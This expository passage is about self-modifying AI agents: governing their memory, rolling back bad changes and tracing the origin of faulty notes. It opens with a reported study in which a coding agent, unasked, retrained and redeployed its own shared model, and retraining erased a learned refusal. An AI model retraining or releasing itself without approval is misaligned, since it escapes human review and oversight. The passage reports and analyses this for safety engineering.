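A list of editable parts is useful only if the system enforces it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), by the AI security company Irregular, describes a system in which one self-hosted model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the application handle users' requests correctly. They didn't mention training. The agent traced the problem to the shared model, trained it further and put the new version into service. The new version then ran both the application and every future instance of the agent.

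Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix elsewhere. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, but they completed the whole replacement less reliably. The experiments show that agents can do this when the system makes it possible, but they give little evidence of how common it is in practice.

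In further tests, retraining had effects beyond the repair. A retrained model memorized sensitive information and could repeat it later without access to the source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned. Either change would affect every service and agent that used the model.

Irregular advises controlling whether a task allows the agent to change the model at all, and how people evaluate and approve the resulting model. Training a model and releasing one can each be ordinary engineering work, so an agent may have permission for both even though nobody approved the combination. An instruction not to retrain the model would help, but denying the agent the access needed to release one is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its task.

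### A proposal for governing memory

Notes need a lighter arrangement because there are so many of them. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose putting a layer of checks between an agent and its memory. They call it Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, or SSGM, and it works as follows:

1. When the agent wants to store something, the layer compares it with a protected set of core facts and rejects it if the two contradict each other.
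2. When the agent looks something up, the layer returns only entries that the user may see, that come from a trusted source and that are recent enough.
3. The system keeps two stores, an editable memory for daily use and a log of raw observations that can only grow.
4. From time to time it corrects the editable memory against the log. If the agent's behaviour has become much worse, it can rebuild the memory from there.

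For step 2, the freshness of an entry falls with the time $\Delta\tau$ since it was last useful:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right).$$

The settings $\eta$ and $\kappa$ control how soon and how steeply it falls. With $\eta = 30$ days, $\kappa = 2$ and a cut-off of 0.1, an entry disappears from view after about 46 days without use. A note about the month-end bug would stay visible from one month to the next, but one about the yearly stock count would disappear well before the next count.

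Lam and colleagues also offer a proof that step 4 limits drift. If each update adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, then $T$ updates can add as much as $T\varepsilon$, but with a correction every $N$ updates the total stays below about $N\varepsilon$ plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. At 0.1% per update, 1,000 updates could add as much as 100%, while correcting every 50 updates would keep the total near 5%. The proof assumes that the error left after a correction never grows, and it would need to be tested whether a foundation model can correct a memory that reliably.

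Nobody has tested SSGM as a whole. Lam and colleagues describe it as a conceptual framework, not software, and leave three hypotheses for later experiments. They expect the checks to slow the agent down. They also warn that a strict check for contradictions could reject a true note when the facts change, for instance when a customer moves house. The check seems at least as likely to accept a false note, because a false note on a subject that no core fact covers would pass.

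### Undoing changes that did not pay off

Some errors will get through any check, so an agent also needs a rule for undoing changes. One of the earliest is the *success-story algorithm*, which Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) used for small learning programs in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. Before each change, the program saves what it needs to restore the old version. At certain points, it checks whether it has earned reward faster since the latest surviving change than since the one before. If it hasn't, it undoes the latest change and repeats the check on the most recent change that remains.

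Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_V$ be the starting points of the changes that survive, oldest first. After every check, the program satisfies

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}.$$

Suppose the shop's agent earns 1 point a day at first. On day 10 it shortens its prompt and starts to earn 2 points a day. On day 20 it adds a search tool, and its reward drops to 0.4 points a day. The outcome depends on when the next check takes place:

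| | Next check on day 30 | Next check on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 34 | 38 |
| Reward per day since the search tool | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reward per day since the shorter prompt | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Reward per day since the start | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Changes undone | Search tool | Search tool, then the prompt |

By day 40, the bad tool has lowered the average so much that the agent also discards a good prompt. It therefore helps to check each change soon after making it, although checking too soon means judging the change on very little evidence.

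The rule credits each change with all the reward that comes after it, including what later changes earn. A change that only makes later improvements possible can therefore survive, much as a parent in the Huxley-Gödel Machine can do well through its descendants. But each change gets only one trial, in whatever conditions follow it. If orders double in December, every change from November looks like a success. The rule also keeps bad changes if the reward favors them. It would have kept the habit of giving unearned refunds, because the customers' ratings went up.

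In the original design, the program can also learn when to run the checks. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) presents this as an advantage, since the program can wait until its statistics are reliable. For an agent with access to a shop's customers, keeping the check dates fixed would be safer, because the timing of a check is part of the evaluator.

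### A false note from generation 5

The success-story algorithm can undo an old change only by undoing everything after it. Developers who know where each change came from can be more selective. Suppose the shop's agent is at generation 12 when a new check finds that the nightly export has been missing orders. The cause is a note from generation 5: "The nightly export no longer reads the old tables." The raw episode shows that the agent made this mistake because it had looked at the log of a night when the export didn't run.

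To find out what else is wrong, the developers need a record of origin for every entry, such as this one (an invented example):

```
id: lesson-31        generation: 6        status: active
text: Leave the old tables out of export tests.
derived from: note-27
evidence of its own: none
used by: cleanup tool (generation 8), prompt (generation 11)
```

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace an agent's evidence, recommends recording both directions, the sources of an entry and whatever later relied on it. Following the links from the false note gives the developers this history:

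| Generation | Change | Derived from | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The false note | A misread log | Withdraw |
| 6 | Lesson: leave the old tables out of export tests | The note | Withdraw |
| 7 | Faster test runner | Test logs | Keep |
| 8 | Cleanup tool that deletes old tables | The lesson | Withdraw |
| 9 | Repair of the refund form | A bug report | Keep |
| 10 | Rule: back up a table before deleting it | The tool's first run, and an instruction from the developer | Keep |
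| 11 | Shorter standing prompt | The lesson and the rule | Rewrite |
| 12 | Check that compares each export with the database | A developer's request | Keep |

Every version from generation 5 onwards contains the false note, but only three later changes need correcting. The backup rule is linked to the cleanup tool, but it stays because the developer's instruction would justify it anyway. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes the same procedure for repairing an agent's memory and its answer to a task. Starting from a known fault, its method traces the possible effects, keeps whatever has independent support, and replays only the affected steps that matter to the answer. The method doesn't find the fault, and finding it took seven generations here.

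The developers could return to generation 4. *ChronoMem* (2026) offers this kind of rollback for an agent's whole memory, and lets users ask for an earlier state in ordinary language. The rollback would remove the false note and everything built on it within minutes, but it would also bring back the broken refund form and remove the check that found the fault. Suppose each generation requires $300 of tests and two hours of a developer's time. The code for the four sound changes would still exist, but each change was written for a version that included the ones before it. Putting them back one at a time would cost $1,200 and take eight hours. Without records of origin, the developers would have to examine all seven later changes, which would cost $2,100 and take fourteen hours.

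The developers could instead start from generation 12, remove the note, the lesson and the tool, rewrite the prompt and test the result once, for $300 and perhaps five hours. If the records are complete, both routes produce practically the same agent. If the records are patchy, starting from generation 4 is safer because it removes any unrecorded changes, which would remain in the agent if the developers started from generation 12.

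Such records are needed in addition to the family tree of versions. If another team had built a warehouse agent from generation 6, the tree would show that the agent had inherited the false note. But an agent from an unrelated lineage could have read the same note in a shared memory store, and only a record of what that agent read would show this.

### How records of origin fail

Recording too many links between memories and their sources can make the records useless. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a new memory inherits the identifiers of every memory and source the agent had retrieved, so a bad source stays traceable through later summaries. But if each session loads thirty lessons, every new note is linked to all thirty, and a single false lesson makes nearly every note suspect. *MemLineage* (2026) weights each link by how much the source contributed, and refuses sensitive actions that depend too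 strongly on an untrusted outside source. The weights narrow the search, but they are estimates, and one that is too low could lead developers to overlook a link they need.

Consolidation often destroys these links, since it merges many episodes with known sources into one summary that doesn't cite them. *Always-On Agents* says that deletion and rollback both require records of origin, and describes a conflict between the two. A log that nobody can alter is ideal for tracing a fault, but the shop can't erase a customer's data from it if she asks.

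A memory system may also keep returning an entry after it has been withdrawn. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems, none of which enforced the withdrawal of a record in every case. Two returned the withdrawn record ranked above its replacement, though one did so only with its default filter overridden. The developers should therefore ask the repaired agent about the export in several ways, and ask again after its next few updates. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* finds little published evidence on whether such repairs last once an agent starts adapting again.

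### What a rollback can't restore

No version of the agent can recover the tables that the cleanup tool deleted. The developers have to restore them from the backups required by the generation 10 rule, and somebody has to send the missing orders to whoever relied on the export. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* classifies, only 27 offer any form of rollback. Some harm can't be undone, and an agent can only compensate for it, for example by sending a correction after a wrong message.

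Rolling back can also cause harm. If the developers restore the agent's records of unfinished work along with its code, generation 4 will find pending refunds that a later version has already paid. If it words its requests to the bank slightly differently than the later version did, the bank will treat them as new and pay the customers twice. The list of the agent's completed payments, messages and deletions should therefore be stored where a rollback can't change it, and the restored version should have to check it before acting.
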